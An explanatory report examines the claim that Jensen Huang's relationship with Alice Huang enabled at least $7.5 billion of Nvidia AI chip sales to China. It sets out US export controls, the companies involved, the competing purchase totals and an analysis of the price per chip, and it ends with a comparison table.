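# The $7.5 billion claim about Nvidia chip sales to China and Jensen Huang's relationship with Alice Huang

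## The companies, people and export rules involved

On November 11, 2026, the Greek technology site Techgear reported that a relationship between Jensen Huang, founder and chief executive of the US chip maker Nvidia, and the Chinese businesswoman Alice Huang had led to $7.5 billion in sales of AI chips to China. Techgear took the figure from *How Jensen Huang's Yearslong Ties to Alice Huang*, which the US technology news site The Information had published a day earlier.

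Nvidia designs graphics processing units (GPUs), which were first used for video games. AI companies such as OpenAI and Meta now buy them to train and run their models. Since 2022, US export controls have limited which of these chips may be shipped to China. Those limits have changed several times, and during the years the claim covers, Chinese companies could access Nvidia hardware both legally and illegally.

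### The people and the companies

Jensen Huang and Alice Huang share a surname but are not related (Delaney, 2026, *This billionaire CEO just admitted to cheating on his wife*). Alice Huang, also known as Huang Le, is a Chinese citizen who was a senior executive at Megaspeed, a company in Singapore. On October 29, 2026, the New York Times reported that US intelligence officials believe she spied for Beijing. The Straits Times' *Who is Alice Huang, the Chinese exec accused of spying* (2026), also citing the New York Times, adds the officials' allegation that she was recruited to gather intelligence.

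Jensen Huang told a congressional panel behind closed doors on December 1, 2026, that he had never provided Alice Huang with confidential or sensitive information, according to CBS News' *Read Jensen Huang's opening statement from his closed-door congressional hearing*. Stanciuc (2026), in *Jensen Huang tells Congress ‘national security must set the boundaries’*, reports a slightly weaker denial, that he does not believe he gave her sensitive data.

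The Information traces the ties between Jensen Huang and Alice Huang to at least 2023, and her dealings with Nvidia's sales staff to before then. *Nvidia Introduced Alibaba to Alice Huang for Workaround on U.S. Export Controls* cites three people with direct knowledge of the matter as saying that Nvidia's sales team introduced her to Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce and cloud group, months before the first chip controls took effect in 2022.

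Megaspeed is a cloud computing company. It was an Nvidia customer and provides computing infrastructure, mainly for AI work, in data centres across South-East Asia, according to *Jensen Huang returns to Nvidia as questions swirl about Megaspeed* (2026). Delaney, citing the Sydney Morning Herald, reports that Chinese companies, including Alibaba, rent computing power from it. US and Singaporean authorities have looked into whether Megaspeed passed chips on to China. The company has denied wrongdoing.

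Accounts of Alice Huang's time at Megaspeed differ. Βλαχάκης (2026) writes in *NVIDIA*, an article on the Greek site Techblog retelling The Information's report, that she was chief executive from March to November 2023. Until that November, Megaspeed belonged to Huang Le Limited, a British Virgin Islands company named after her Chinese name. Another Singapore company then took it over. Megaspeed says she left much later, in August 2025, according to Reuters' *Alice Huang-linked firms listed $270 mil. in AI servers in China* (2026). Both dates can be right if she gave up the top post in 2023 and stayed on in another role.

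When Alice Huang's part in Megaspeed ended matters for the claim because, according to Delaney, the New York Times reported that the company bought heavily in roughly the two years before October 2026. If she left in November 2023, she had been gone for about a year when that period began. If she stayed until August 2025, she was there for most of its first year, and the buying after that continued without her, at least formally.

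The other company that comes up repeatedly is Shanghai Century Litong, which rents out powerful servers inside China. It was founded in June 2023. Four months later, Βλαχάκης writes, it was an Nvidia "preferred cloud partner", a status that brings priority access to chips. Βλαχάκης also cites The Information's report that Alice Huang's sister, Huang Yu, indirectly controlled the founding shareholder, which left in 2024. Reuters, working from corporate records, reports that Century Litong began as a subsidiary of Shanghai Century Longteng. Longteng's backers once included a state-backed Shanghai fund and an investment company linked to Huang Yu and to Alice Huang's husband, Kang Wei. Lettall Electronic, a manufacturer, invested in Century Litong in 2023 and owned all of it by mid-2024, which is consistent with the date The Information gives for the founding shareholder's exit. Reuters could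 not reach Alice Huang, Huang Yu or Kang Wei, and neither Century Litong nor Nvidia answered its questions.

Century Litong operates in China, where any restricted chip needs an explanation. The same chip may be permitted at Megaspeed, which operates outside China.

### The export controls by date

The Bureau of Industry and Security, an agency of the US Commerce Department, writes the export rules. Exporters need a licence to send controlled chips to certain countries or buyers. For most of the period since 2022, the Bureau has reviewed licence applications for advanced chips bound for China with a presumption that it will deny them.

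**2022.** In late August the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to ship two products to China: the A100, then the standard chip for AI work, and its successor, the H100. General rules followed on October 7. They applied to a chip only if it passed two thresholds at once. It had to compute about as fast as an A100 or faster, and it had to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. (Companies train large AI models on thousands of chips working together, so a slow connection between chips holds back the whole cluster.)

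Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, versions of the A100 and H100 for the Chinese market. They had much the same computing power, but Nvidia cut the speed of the connection to 400 gigabytes per second. That put them under the threshold, and for about a year Nvidia could sell them in China without a licence.

On October 17, 2023, the Bureau dropped the test of connection speed and made "total processing performance" the main measure. This is how many trillion operations a chip can do per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. A data-centre chip that scores 4,800 or more needs a licence. An A800 can do about 624 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so it scores 624 × 8 = 4,992, just over the limit. An H800 can do about 1,979 trillion, so it scores 15,832, more than three times the limit. The new rules were due to take effect in mid-November, but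 the government applied them to Nvidia's chips from October 23.

The Bureau also began requiring a licence to export such chips to any company that was headquartered in China or had an ultimate parent headquartered there, wherever the chips were going. An exporter therefore needed a licence to send H100s to an Alibaba subsidiary in Singapore, but not to a Singapore company without a Chinese parent, because Singapore was not on the list of countries for which the Bureau required a licence. Much of the trade at issue in the Megaspeed affair depends on that difference.

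Nvidia announced the **H200** in November 2023, a few weeks after the change. It pairs the H100's processor with larger and faster memory, so it has the same score as the H100 and needed a licence for China from its release. On December 8, 2025, President Donald Trump announced that approved customers in China could have the H200, with the US government to receive 25 per cent of the sales. Exporters still needed a licence, but in January 2026 the Bureau replaced the presumption of refusal with a case-by-case review, subject to conditions that included a cap on volumes and testing in the United States. The Information's account covers shipments from 2023 onward, and there was hardly any lawful way to send an H200 to China before January 2026.

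A new export rule took effect on **November 19, 2026**. It requires exporters to get a licence for advanced AI chips that will go into data centres supplying significant computing power to Chinese companies, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Earlier controls applied almost entirely to a chip's destination and the company that received it. With some exceptions, they did not cover Chinese companies that rented time on chips in other countries. The new rule came into force nine days after The Information published its report, so it did not apply to any of the transactions in that report.

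### What "sales to China" can mean

Four different transactions can stand behind the phrase, and their legal standing differs.

In a **direct sale**, the simplest case, Nvidia, or a server maker or distributor working with it, ships chips to a customer in China. Whether such a sale breached export rules depends on the chip model and the date. The A100 and H100 could be sold without a licence until the end of August 2022, and the A800 and H800 until October 2023. The H200 always needed a licence. Nvidia also kept selling weaker chips in China after each round of controls, so a large sum in sales to Chinese customers is not in itself a sign of a breach.

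Century Litong got large quantities of A800s and H800s through **resale from distributors' stock**, according to The Information's account as Βλαχάκης gives it. Distributors buy chips from Nvidia and hold them until they have a customer. Stock they had brought into China before the 2023 cut-off had entered lawfully, and Century Litong, which opened that June, had about four months to buy such chips without difficulty. The legality of later purchases is harder to judge because it depends on where the chips were and when the distributors sold them. US rules cover some changes of end user within a country as well as shipments across a border, and stock still outside China in late October 2023 needed a licence to enter. In such a resale, Nvidia has already been paid, possibly months earlier, so counting the resale as another Nvidia sale would count the same chip twice.

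**Diversion** means a seller delivers chips to a permitted buyer in a permitted place, and somebody then sends them on to China. Doing this without a licence has been unlawful since 2022 for A100s and H100s, since October 2023 for A800s and H800s, and at all times for H200s. Whoever sends the chips on breaks the rules, and so does the original seller if it knew where they would end up. Under US export law, awareness of a high probability counts as knowledge. A seller deceived by its customer is in a different position. US authorities have been investigating whether Megaspeed helped Chinese customers obtain restricted Nvidia technology. Stanciuc reports that Jensen Huang told Congress Megaspeed did not divert chips to China.

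With **remote access**, only data crosses the border. A company in Malaysia or Singapore owns the chips and keeps them there, and a customer in Shanghai or Hangzhou logs in and pays for the hours used. Megaspeed's cloud business with Chinese companies works this way. For the customer, this is close to owning the hardware, but until recently the law treated it very differently. Remote access was generally lawful until November 19, 2026, provided the chips' owner was allowed to have them. Military and weapons work was an exception, and in May 2025 the Bureau warned that supplying chips knowing they would train models for such purposes could require a licence.

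Press accounts of the affair often fail to distinguish between these transactions. EconoTimes' *Nvidia chips worth at least $7.5 billion reach China, YTN reports* (2026), which relays a South Korean broadcast, says in its headline that the chips reached China. But the article says that the network supplied chips "or access to their computing power", and that it remained unclear how much hardware physically reached the country. Βλαχάκης writes that some of the hardware ended up in data centres that serve Alibaba and the internet company Tencent, which also doesn't establish where it is. Restricted chips in a data centre in Shanghai would point to diversion or an unlawful sale, while if the data centre is in Malaysia, the arrangement may have been lawful remote access. Tencent told Reuters that it has never had any commercial relationship with Megaspeed or its subsidiaries.

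A total that mixes the four therefore cannot be judged legal or illegal as a whole. Part of the money could be for smuggled chips, part for old stock resold inside China, and part for machines that never left South-East Asia.

### Chronology, November 8 to 23, 2026

The sequence below begins ten days after the New York Times published the officials' suspicions about Alice Huang.

- **November 8.** Jensen Huang admits in an email to staff, which the company published as Nvidia's *A Message to Our Company*, that he was unfaithful to his wife. He does not name Alice Huang. The same day Nvidia's board opens an independent investigation into reports that a foreign intelligence effort had targeted him, and states that it has "no reason to believe" that national security or company secrets were compromised.
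- **November 10.** The independent directors announce that they have hired Joon H. Kim, a former acting US attorney in New York, and his law firm to run the investigation, according to Nvidia. The Information publishes its report.
- **November 11.** Techgear and other outlets repeat the figure. The board accepts Jensen Huang's resignation, a day before the public hears of it, as EconoTimes' *Nvidia Founder Jensen Huang Resigns as President, CEO and Board Member* (2026) notes from a company filing.
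- **November 12.** Nvidia announces that Jensen Huang has resigned as president, chief executive and director. It gives no reason. Colette Kress, the chief financial officer, becomes interim chief executive, and Harvey C. Jones becomes chair of the board.
- **Before November 23.** The board sets up a committee on national security and export controls. Jones says that the board "does not intend" to bring Jensen Huang back, as Nolan (2026), in *Nvidia board votes unanimously to reinstate Jensen Huang*, recalls.
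- **November 23.** The board reinstates him by a unanimous vote. Nvidia explains that the directors were satisfied with his candour and that, after hearing from senior US officials, they saw no national security risk in his return. The investigation continues. On the same day the Commerce Department adds Megaspeed to its trade blacklist.

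## Sums reported before November 10, 2026

News organisations had been publishing totals for Megaspeed's purchases for about a year before The Information's figure appeared. The two totals that other outlets repeat most often, $2 billion and $4.8 billion, come from the New York Times, which took them from trade records of goods entering Malaysia.

### The $2 billion figure

In October 2025, The New York Times' *A Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales* reported the first total, nearly $2 billion. It drew on records from ImportGenius, a trade data platform, that list more than 200 shipments of restricted Nvidia technology between June 2024 and June 2025. The buyer was Speedmatrix, Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, which dates from early 2024. Megaspeed bought about half of the total in the first three months. For comparison, Nvidia's worldwide data-centre sales came to roughly $115 billion in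 a year.

The newspaper printed one of the records, which shows that Speedmatrix imported $25.4 million worth of servers containing H800 chips on June 27, 2024. The servers had come by air from Los Angeles to Kuala Lumpur. By then, exporting the H800 to China required a licence, but exporting it to a Malaysian buyer without a Chinese parent company did not.

The exporter in that record, and the seller of most of the hardware, was Aivres Systems of San Jose, California. The $2 billion is therefore mostly the value of complete servers that Aivres sold, and Nvidia's own revenue from them would have been smaller. The New York Times identifies Aivres as the US subsidiary of Inspur, a Chinese technology company that the US government added to its trade blacklist, the Entity List, in 2023. Nvidia may not sell to Inspur without a licence. Legal experts told the newspaper that Aivres could still buy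 Nvidia chips without one, because it is based in California and records its sales as a US company.

The New York Times's sources said US officials suspected that some of the chips in these servers had gone to China, but had no conclusive evidence. Later accounts went further. On October 13, 2025, a letter from Senator Cotton's office (2025) to the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, cited the report as "yet another case of diversion". A year later, Tom's Hardware's *Alice Huang reportedly instrumental in securing over $7.5 billion of Nvidia AI* (2026) described Megaspeed as a company previously "accused of smuggling $2 billion worth of Nvidia chips", though that figure was the total for everything Speedmatrix imported.

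### The $4.6 billion and $4.8 billion figures

Bloomberg published its own investigation in December 2025. According to an opinion piece on *Rod's Substack* (Dubitsky, 2026), Bloomberg's analysis of customs records put the Nvidia hardware that Speedmatrix received at $4.6 billion or more, or roughly 136,000 GPUs. Thairath Online reports that more than half were Blackwell chips, the generation after the H100 and H200. It also reports that Megaspeed had $5.7 million in cash at the end of 2023, so the company went on to import hardware worth about 800 times that amount.

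The New York Times reported the $4.8 billion figure in late October 2026, in its article about the intelligence officials' suspicions, again using ImportGenius data. According to EconoTimes' *Nvidia CEO Says Megaspeed Ties Were Routine After China Intelligence Report* (2026), a Malaysian sister company of Megaspeed, presumably Speedmatrix, bought "at least" $4.8 billion of equipment containing Nvidia chips between June 2024 and February 2026. Techgear reported over $4.8 billion in two years, rounding up from about 21 months.

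These dates are more exact than Delaney's "roughly two years". If Alice Huang left the company in August 2025, she was there for about two-thirds of the period. If she left in November 2023, she had been gone about seven months when the period began.

The totals are hard to reconcile. In October 2025 the New York Times reported that shipments of advanced Nvidia chips had stopped by late July, with the count at about $2 billion. A year later its total was $2.8 billion higher. Bloomberg found $787 million of imports after Nvidia says it cut Megaspeed off in 2025 (Stanciuc 2026, *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban*), which leaves about $2 billion of the difference unexplained. Bloomberg also found that Megaspeed had completed most of its purchases of Nvidia processors in the six weeks before May 15, 2025, according to Crypto News Navigator. If "most" refers to value,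 Megaspeed spent more than $2.3 billion in those six weeks, which is more than the New York Times first counted for the whole year. Probably the first count missed many shipments, or much of what Megaspeed bought that spring arrived after the count ended.

The $4.6 billion and $4.8 billion figures largely cover the same goods, so adding them together would double-count. Adding the $2 billion would also double-count, because the New York Times' later total includes it.

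In May 2026, Culper Research, a short seller that profits when a company's share price falls, alleged that a smuggling ring may account for over $43 billion of Nvidia's fiscal 2026 revenue, or more than 20 per cent, according to *The Hater’s Guide To Megaspeed* (Zitron, 2026). That is about nine times Bloomberg's count for Speedmatrix. If Culper were right, most of the hardware would have had to go through other companies or be missing from the customs data.

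Culper also alleged that Alibaba financed Megaspeed through a Singapore subsidiary. Dubitsky writes that the Financial Times later corroborated this, reporting that Alibaba's Singapore arm had lent money to Speedmatrix, which pledged its entire business as collateral. Such a loan would help explain how a company with $5.7 million in cash could buy so much. It doesn't show where the machines are, since a customer might also lend to a cloud company to secure computing power abroad.

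### From purchases to chips in China

Nvidia's revenue by country is a poor guide to where its hardware goes, because the company assigns revenue to the place where customers book their invoices. Its revenue from Singapore rose from $2.3 billion in fiscal 2023 to $23.7 billion in fiscal 2025, Fortune (2025) reported. But Nvidia says that goods invoiced in Singapore almost always ship elsewhere, and that shipments to customers based in Singapore made up only 2 per cent of its revenue in 2025.

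The Megaspeed totals are better evidence than that, because they come from import records, which place the servers in Malaysia on a given date. The records don't show where the servers went afterwards. Some may be running in Malaysia, and others may have moved lawfully to Indonesia, where the New York Times reports that Megaspeed also supplied data centres. The data centres in both countries appeared to serve customers in China remotely. The import records would look the same if somebody had sent some of the servers on to China.

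An investigator would need Malaysian export records or a count of the chips still in Malaysia to find out how many reached China. Counting them is difficult because, as Tom's Hardware's *Former Chinese gaming company with China govt ties accused of smuggling* explains, Nvidia sells most of its data-centre GPUs through distributors and companies that build them into servers, and individual chips are much harder to trace after that.

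Bloomberg attempted such a comparison and found that Megaspeed's imports far exceeded the hardware in its known data centres. This is the strongest evidence from before November 2026 that something was amiss. The gap could mean that chips were diverted, or that Megaspeed had equipment in storage or at sites Bloomberg did not know about. Malaysia's trade ministry said at the time that there was no clear evidence of violations and asked for any credible information.

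Some of the hardware may have been in storage. In September 2024 an official from the US Bureau of Industry and Security visited the data centre that Megaspeed used at Sedenak Tech Park in Malaysia and found Nvidia equipment still in boxes. Three people familiar with the visit told the New York Times that this worried officials. Some companies pass inspections by showing the hardware and then ship it elsewhere. But a company that buys hardware faster than it can build data centres would also have unopened boxes.

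The rush of buying in spring 2025 is similarly ambiguous. The Biden administration had drawn up a permit system for chip exports to South-East Asia, which was due to start on May 15 and which President Trump later scrapped. Any buyer in the region, honest or not, had a reason to order before that date.

The Straits Times' *Megaspeed’s US$13b in AI computing deals* (2026) reports an even larger sum, about $13.3 billion, based on internal records that Reuters reviewed. That sum includes loans and deposits, and it also does not measure chips sent to China.

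### What Nvidia and Megaspeed replied

In October 2025, Nvidia spokesman John Rizzo told the New York Times that Nvidia's compliance team had examined Megaspeed's ownership and found that it belonged to a company "based and headquartered outside China, with no China shareholders". The ownership mattered because the same purchases would have been illegal if Megaspeed had still been a Chinese subsidiary. Rizzo also said that Nvidia had visited Megaspeed's facilities several times, most recently that week, and had "found no evidence of diversion", and that Megaspeed was running "a small commercial cloud". Megaspeed said that it complied fully with all applicable laws, including US export controls, and declined to comment further.

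The New York Times reported that Megaspeed's director, a Singaporean based in Shanghai, also owned the shell company that held Megaspeed. A human resources manager at the Singapore office said that she had met few of the company's directors, and that most of them were based in China and seldom came. Megaspeed was registered in Singapore, but these accounts leave open where it really had its headquarters. Nvidia officials said that Megaspeed had raised no red flags, but Aaron Bartnick, who worked on technology security in the Biden administration, saw "many red flags" that he thought should have made Nvidia's executives question the sales.

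"A small commercial cloud" is an odd description of a company that had imported nearly $2 billion worth of servers and that Bloomberg identified two months later as Nvidia's largest buyer in South-East Asia. Rizzo may have been describing what was running when Nvidia's staff visited, in which case the visits do not account for the rest of the equipment.

Nvidia kept to this position for another year. On October 29, 2026, Jensen Huang told Bloomberg that Nvidia had reviewed where Megaspeed deployed its GPUs, and he called the relationship "normal and not unusual". The company told the New York Times that it had investigated the diversion claims and debunked them. By then Megaspeed had changed its reply, saying that its current leadership had hired outside lawyers and opened an internal investigation, and that the company would cooperate with the US government.

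US investigators asked Nvidia for its Megaspeed sales records in May 2025, and Nvidia later barred Megaspeed from new purchases, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Placed Megaspeed on No-Sales List After Records Request* (2026). Jensen Huang has since said Nvidia did this because Megaspeed had refused to open some boxes for it, according to Forlini's *Jensen Huang says Nvidia blacklisted Megaspeed because it wouldn't open some boxes* (2026).

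That explanation weakens the earlier assurances. If the host keeps some boxes shut, visitors can find no evidence of diversion and still not know whether all the chips are there. The explanation also leaves unclear whether the ban was already in force in October 2025, when Nvidia confirmed that Megaspeed had placed no new orders for months but did not say why. If it was, Nvidia knew at least part of the reason.

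### Singapore's investigation

Singapore found insufficient evidence against Alice Huang, but its investigation of Megaspeed and six other people was still open on November 12, 2026, according to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Singapore’s Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026). None of the six had been in Singapore since the investigation began. The ministry's statement contradicts several accounts, including EconoTimes' report on the South Korean broadcast, that Singapore closed the Megaspeed case for lack of evidence.

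Singapore's police and customs service started the inquiry in February 2025, without a request from any other country. They suspected several companies of making false declarations when buying servers. The servers had passed through Singapore to Malaysia, and the police wanted to know whether they had then gone elsewhere. Singapore's home affairs minister, K. Shanmugam, said in March 2025 that the authorities did "not know for certain" whether Malaysia was the final destination (Fortune, 2025).

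On June 24, 2025, the US Bureau of Industry and Security carried out a check at Megaspeed with Alice Huang present. Singapore's police interviewed her the same day and impounded her passport. After consulting the Attorney-General's Chambers, they concluded in February 2026 that there was insufficient evidence that she had committed any offence relating to the declarations. But they found that she had knowingly given them inaccurate information to play down her role in Megaspeed. They gave her a stern warning, barred her from returning and handed back her passport on February 26, and she left that day. The ministry says Singapore never investigated her for espionage.

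In explaining why the police began investigating her in 2025, the ministry describes her as Megaspeed's "then-CEO, Chairperson, and one of the key controllers". Her formal posts ended in November 2023, according to Koh (2026) in *Alice Huang barred from re-entering Singapore after providing inaccurate information to police*, so she may have kept control after that. According to Stanciuc, Nvidia's lawyer told a White House official that she was "not as important" at Megaspeed as she claimed. The police finding suggests instead that she understated her role, at least to them.

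Evidence is lacking partly because Singapore's police needed records from the countries where the servers came from and where they ended up. The police asked Supermicro, a US server supplier, for information, but the ministry says the company cooperated only to a limited extent. Singapore raised this with US authorities in July 2025, and repeatedly with the Justice Department and the FBI from September. It says it has received little help.

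Even if Singapore's police complete their investigation, they will have answered a narrower question than the one US officials are asking. Singapore does not enforce other countries' export controls, so its police are looking for false declarations under Singapore law. They may also be looking at partly different hardware. Most of the equipment in the New York Times' first total came from Aivres, and the one shipment whose record the newspaper printed flew directly from Los Angeles to Kuala Lumpur.

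## The Information's report and the origin of the $7.5 billion figure

The $7.5 billion figure is harder to check than the totals from The New York Times and Bloomberg, which came from import records that other reporters can consult. The Information attributed its account to unnamed people, and its account covers a network of companies in China, Singapore and Malaysia, not just Megaspeed.

The article appeared on November 10, 2026, behind a paywall. Non-subscribers can read only its headline and most of a one-sentence summary, so they depend on other outlets' retellings for the rest. Reuters reported on it the same day. *黃仁勳出軌︱美媒指黃樂靠關係 助75億美元晶片輸華* (2026), from the Hong Kong news site 星島頭條, and the broadcast by South Korea's YTN that EconoTimes relayed both draw on Reuters. Βλαχάκης gives more detail about the companies. These versions disagree on several points, and it is often impossible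 to tell which is right without the original text.

### The wording and the sources

The Information wrote in its headline that Jensen Huang's ties to Alice Huang "Enabled $7 Billion-Plus Nvidia Chip Sales to China", and in its summary described "a rapport that facilitated the shipment of at least $7.5 billion" worth of chips. The amounts agree, but the claim in the headline is stronger. "Enabled" implies that the sales would not have happened without the ties, while "facilitated" could mean only that the rapport made shipments quicker or easier, and many of them might have gone ahead anyway.

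"Sales" and "shipment" also differ in meaning. Most readers will assume from the headline that Nvidia was the seller, but a shipment can also come from a reseller. The summary is probably the better guide to what the reporters thought they could support, because headlines have to be short and editors often write them.

Βλαχάκης describes the sources as people who know the case. 星島頭條, citing Reuters, describes them as two people who know Alice Huang. According to them, she used her relationship with Jensen Huang to get at least $7.5 billion worth of chips into China.

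Two people who know Alice Huang might have worked on the orders themselves, or they might be repeating what she told them. This matters because she may have exaggerated her influence. At a technology event in Taiwan in June 2024, she said she could summon Jensen Huang, according to YTN. Nvidia's lawyer has also suggested that she overstated her position at Megaspeed, although Singapore's police found that she had played it down to them.

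It is also unclear whether the two people vouched for the sum or only for how Alice Huang obtained chips, with the sum coming from somewhere else. Βλαχάκης attributes the number of chips to The Information's sources and does not mention invoices or shipping records supporting it. YTN's account included no response from Alice Huang or Nvidia. Elsewhere, Nvidia has said that it found no evidence of diversion at Megaspeed, and Megaspeed has denied wrongdoing.

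### Century Litong and Alice Huang's family

The Taiwanese trade paper DIGITIMES gives Century Litong the key role in the headline of its retelling, *黃樂涉75億美元NVIDIA晶片交易 上海世紀利通扮關鍵角色* (2026). Tom's Hardware also describes a "labyrinth" of companies centred on Century Litong and connected to Megaspeed.

Century Litong is connected to Alice Huang through Hexi Investment, a private equity firm in Shanghai. Kang Wei, whom Reuters identifies as her husband, founded Hexi after working as a stock market strategist and fund manager. She began her own career at Hexi, according to *Alice Huang's Rise* (Zhou, 2026). Hexi first bought shares, then bought control of listed companies, and later moved into games companies and data centres.

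In 2021 Hexi bought 27 per cent of Shanghai Century Longteng, a data-centre developer where Kang Wei also worked as an executive, according to the private intelligence company Tesari. CNBC published Tesari's analysis, and 劉 (2026) summarises it in *黃樂遭疑牽線華為與輝達晶片供應鏈 還暗助超微電腦走私產品至中國*. Century Litong started out in 2023 as a Century Longteng subsidiary.

The Information reported that Alice Huang's sister, Huang Yu, indirectly controlled Century Litong's founding shareholder. If that shareholder was Century Longteng, Hexi's 27 per cent stake alone would not have been enough for control. A Shanghai state-backed fund had also invested, and 劉 names the games company Century Huatong as the major shareholder behind the developer. The family may have held more through other companies, or The Information may have meant a different shareholder.

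The similar names of Century Longteng and another business, Shanghai Longteng, add to the confusion. The "Long" in each name is a different Chinese character, but both are spelled the same way in English. Alice Huang founded Shanghai Longteng about ten years ago and transferred her shares to Huang Yu in 2017. Huang Yu then held a majority stake until January 2026, according to *黃仁勳出軌丨黃樂旗下公司據報曾獲對華禁售輝達晶片*, an account of Bloomberg's reporting in the Hong Kong newspaper 信報.

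These records establish a family connection to Century Litong's founding, but they don't show that Alice Huang ran the company or decided what it bought. The founding shareholder left in 2024, so any influence Alice Huang had on later purchases can't have come from her sister's indirect holding.

信報 also cites The Information as reporting that Kang Wei got to know Jensen Huang in the 2010s. The earliest date in The Information's summary for Jensen Huang's ties to Alice Huang is 2023. The people behind Century Litong may therefore have been able to reach Jensen Huang years earlier without her. That makes it harder to attribute the network's access to chips to her relationship with him.

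### Priority access and distributors' stock

Century Litong became an Nvidia preferred cloud partner in October 2023, four months after its founding. Βλαχάκης writes that this happened shortly after the United States extended its controls to the A800 and H800. The new rules came out on October 17, so if both dates are right, Nvidia granted the status in the second half of that month.

Four months is quick for a new company. The family's connections may explain it, but so may commercial considerations. Century Litong's parent was a data-centre developer, and Century Huatong had been buying Nvidia chips in large quantities since 2023, according to CNBC reporting cited by 劉. A supplier could reasonably expect a company with those backers to become a large customer. Nvidia has not explained the decision publicly and did not answer Reuters' questions about Century Litong.

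The timing also limited the value of priority access. By the end of that month, the A800 and H800 required a licence for export to China, like the A100 and H100. Priority access would have helped Century Litong obtain the weaker chips Nvidia later made for China, such as the H20, but would not have given it a lawful way to get an H100 in Shanghai.

Century Litong instead got its A800s and H800s from distributors' stock. The retellings describe the quantity only as "large". Nvidia's staff may have helped by telling Century Litong which distributors still had stock, or by asking a distributor to favour it. Either would fit the report of a rapport that "facilitated" shipments without adding to Nvidia's sales, since the distributors had already bought the chips.

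### Megaspeed and its Malaysian subsidiary

Outside China, the network consisted mainly of Megaspeed and its Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix. Megaspeed began as the Singapore arm of 7Road, a Chinese online games company. In March 2023 Alice Huang bought it through Huang Le Limited and renamed it. According to Zhou, 7Road and Century Huatong were both part of the chain of deals around Hexi, and the same group of investors backed many of those deals. Megaspeed and Century Litong therefore came out of the same business circle within a few months of each other.

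According to YTN, Speedmatrix secured Alibaba as a major customer under an arrangement that used servers and intellectual property as collateral. Alibaba, Tencent and smaller Chinese AI companies then used the network's computing capacity for training AI models and other work.

Speedmatrix's legal position was very different from Century Litong's, because the export rules generally let a Malaysian company without a Chinese parent import H100s and rent them to Chinese customers. The Information's report, as others retell it, treats the two companies as parts of one supply network. This combines hardware that needed a licence for its destination with hardware that did not, though it may describe the business accurately.

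### Alice Huang's reported help with delayed orders

Βλαχάκης writes that Alice Huang used her contacts at Nvidia and its distributors whenever availability problems held up orders. YTN instead attributes the suspended or delayed orders to US export controls, and says she used her connections with Nvidia "and others" to secure supplies.

If the chips were merely scarce, she was asking to get them ahead of other customers. Nvidia could not make enough H100s to meet demand in 2023 and much of 2024, and buyers everywhere pressed their contacts for the same favour. Such a favour can be unfair to other customers, but it is lawful if the buyer is allowed to have the chips.

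An order blocked by export controls is more serious than one held up by a shortage. Someone at Nvidia, a distributor or a server maker would have doubted whether the shipment was lawful, and anyone who pushed it through would need to show how they settled that doubt. The two explanations can overlap, since controls reduce the supply available to Chinese buyers. YTN's version had gone through Reuters and a Korean broadcast before EconoTimes put it into English, so a shortage caused partly by export controls could easily have been misreported as an order blocked by them.

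Both accounts of this help describe her contacts as people at Nvidia and other companies, and neither describes Jensen Huang intervening himself. YTN did link her access to supplies to her personal relationship with him. Nvidia's staff may have known of the relationship and treated her requests accordingly, without any instruction from him. Or she may have had good contacts of her own in the sales department, which she had dealt with since before 2023. Neither account gives an example of a delayed order with the name of the person who released it, which would help to decide between these explanations.

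### The count of 240,000 chips

The Information's sources put the number of restricted chips at about 240,000. Most were H100s and H200s, with a smaller number of older A100s, according to Βλαχάκης.

Companies usually install these chips in servers that hold eight each, so 240,000 chips would fill 30,000 servers. A server with eight H100s can draw about 10 kilowatts, which brings the total to some 300 megawatts before cooling, enough for several large data centres. China later approved orders for 400,000 H200s by three of its biggest technology companies, Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, according to HotHardware's *China Shifts Stance On NVIDIA H200 Chip Imports During CEO's Visit*. If The Information's count is right, one network had already supplied more than half that number of restricted chips.

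Century Litong's best-documented purchases in The Information's report are A800s and H800s, but Βλαχάκης lists neither among the 240,000 chips. They may be a small remainder, or the sources may have counted H800s as H100s. The count may also exclude them because they entered China lawfully, in which case the purchases that explain how Century Litong got started contribute nothing to the $7.5 billion.

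"Restricted" is also ambiguous here. Tom's Hardware calls all 240,000 "banned chips", which is accurate for any sent to China without a licence but would be wrong for an H100 that stayed with a permitted owner in Malaysia.

Βλαχάκης writes that some of the hardware ended up in data centres that serve Alibaba and Tencent. YTN's account did not specify how many chips each company used. Tencent told Reuters that it had never owned or operated the Shanghai data centre where Century Litong kept many of its servers, although it owns about 10 per cent of Century Huatong, which developed the site. In a longer version of the statement, which appears in China Money Network's *China AI Financing Records Link $270 Million in Servers to Alice Huang-Connected* (2026), Tencent said that its investment was about games and that it relies on hosting providers for its data centres. It did not rule out that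 one of those providers used chips from the network.

### The price per chip

Dividing the sum by the count gives an average price:

$7,500,000,000 ÷ 240,000 = $31,250 per chip

Rounding has little effect on the average. If "about 240,000" means 235,000 to 245,000, the average is between roughly $30,600 and $31,900. But the sum is "at least" $7.5 billion, so the true average could be higher.

An average of $31,250 is plausible for these chips. Estimates of the H100's price in 2023 and 2024 were mostly between $25,000 and $40,000, and HotHardware estimates $30,000 to $40,000 for the H200. An A100 cost much less, perhaps $10,000 to $15,000, so a large share of them would lower the average. If a fifth of the 240,000 chips were A100s at $10,000 each, the H100s and H200s would have to average about $36,600 for the total to reach $7.5 billion, which is still within the usual range.

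Complete servers cost more because the buyer also pays for processors, memory, networking and the assembler's margin. Prices can be even higher in China. *爆买48亿美元，黄乐到底怎么做到的？* (茉莉聊聊天, 2026), a commentary on a Chinese news site, cites an April 2026 Reuters report that a server with eight B300s, a much newer Nvidia chip, cost about $550,000 in the United States and about 7 million yuan, or nearly $1 million, in China. Dealers, financiers and carriers each add a margin for the risk they take. The table compares The Information's average with the prices that other figures imply.

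| Hardware | Price per chip | What the price covers |
|---|---|---|
| Chips in The Information's total | $31,250 | Unclear |
| H200, estimate in HotHardware | $30,000 to $40,000 | The chip alone |
| Speedmatrix's imports, as Bloomberg counted them | About $33,800 | Imported hardware, with more than half the chips from the newer Blackwell generation |
| 512 servers that Century Litong leased in 2024, from China Money Network | About $48,800, assuming eight chips per server | Servers, at the value declared for financing |
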